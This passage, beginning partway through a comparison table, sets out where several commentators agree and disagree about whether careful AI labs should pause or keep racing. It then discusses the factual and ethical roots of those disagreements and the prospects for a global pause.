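| Alexander | Futility, influence and preference, for the most careful labs | Part of effort, since those labs may fail to agree on a pause |
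| Mowshowitz | Part of effort, since Anthropic sometimes gives something up for safety | Futility; influence at Anthropic's current standards; preference for a full pause |
| Irving | Futility, if a trial pause fails | Futility as a reason not to try one |
| Buterin | None clearly | Influence, because any lab could claim it |
| Carlsmith | Preference, at least for having the means to slow down; probably some influence | Futility as a reason not to prepare controls |

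Most of their disagreements are about facts. They differ on how likely alignment is to succeed without a global pause, how large a lead the careful labs will have, and whether rivals or governments would respond if one lab stopped. A limited pause could provide evidence within weeks about whether others would respond, but evidence about alignment's chances may come too late to use.

The outlook for Plan A is also uncertain. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists the common objections that America would never do it and that China would never do it. If both objections are right, campaigning for a global pause has little value except to prepare for a time when one of the two countries changes its position.

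The ethical disagreement would remain even if everyone accepted the same risk estimates. Suppose a careful lab lowered the risk of extinction from 20% to 15% by joining the race. Alexander could call that a good reason to join. Mowshowitz could accept the calculation and still say the lab was doing something evil, perhaps for a sufficient reason. Buterin would ask who had decided this lab was the careful one, and whether it would accept the same argument from a rival.
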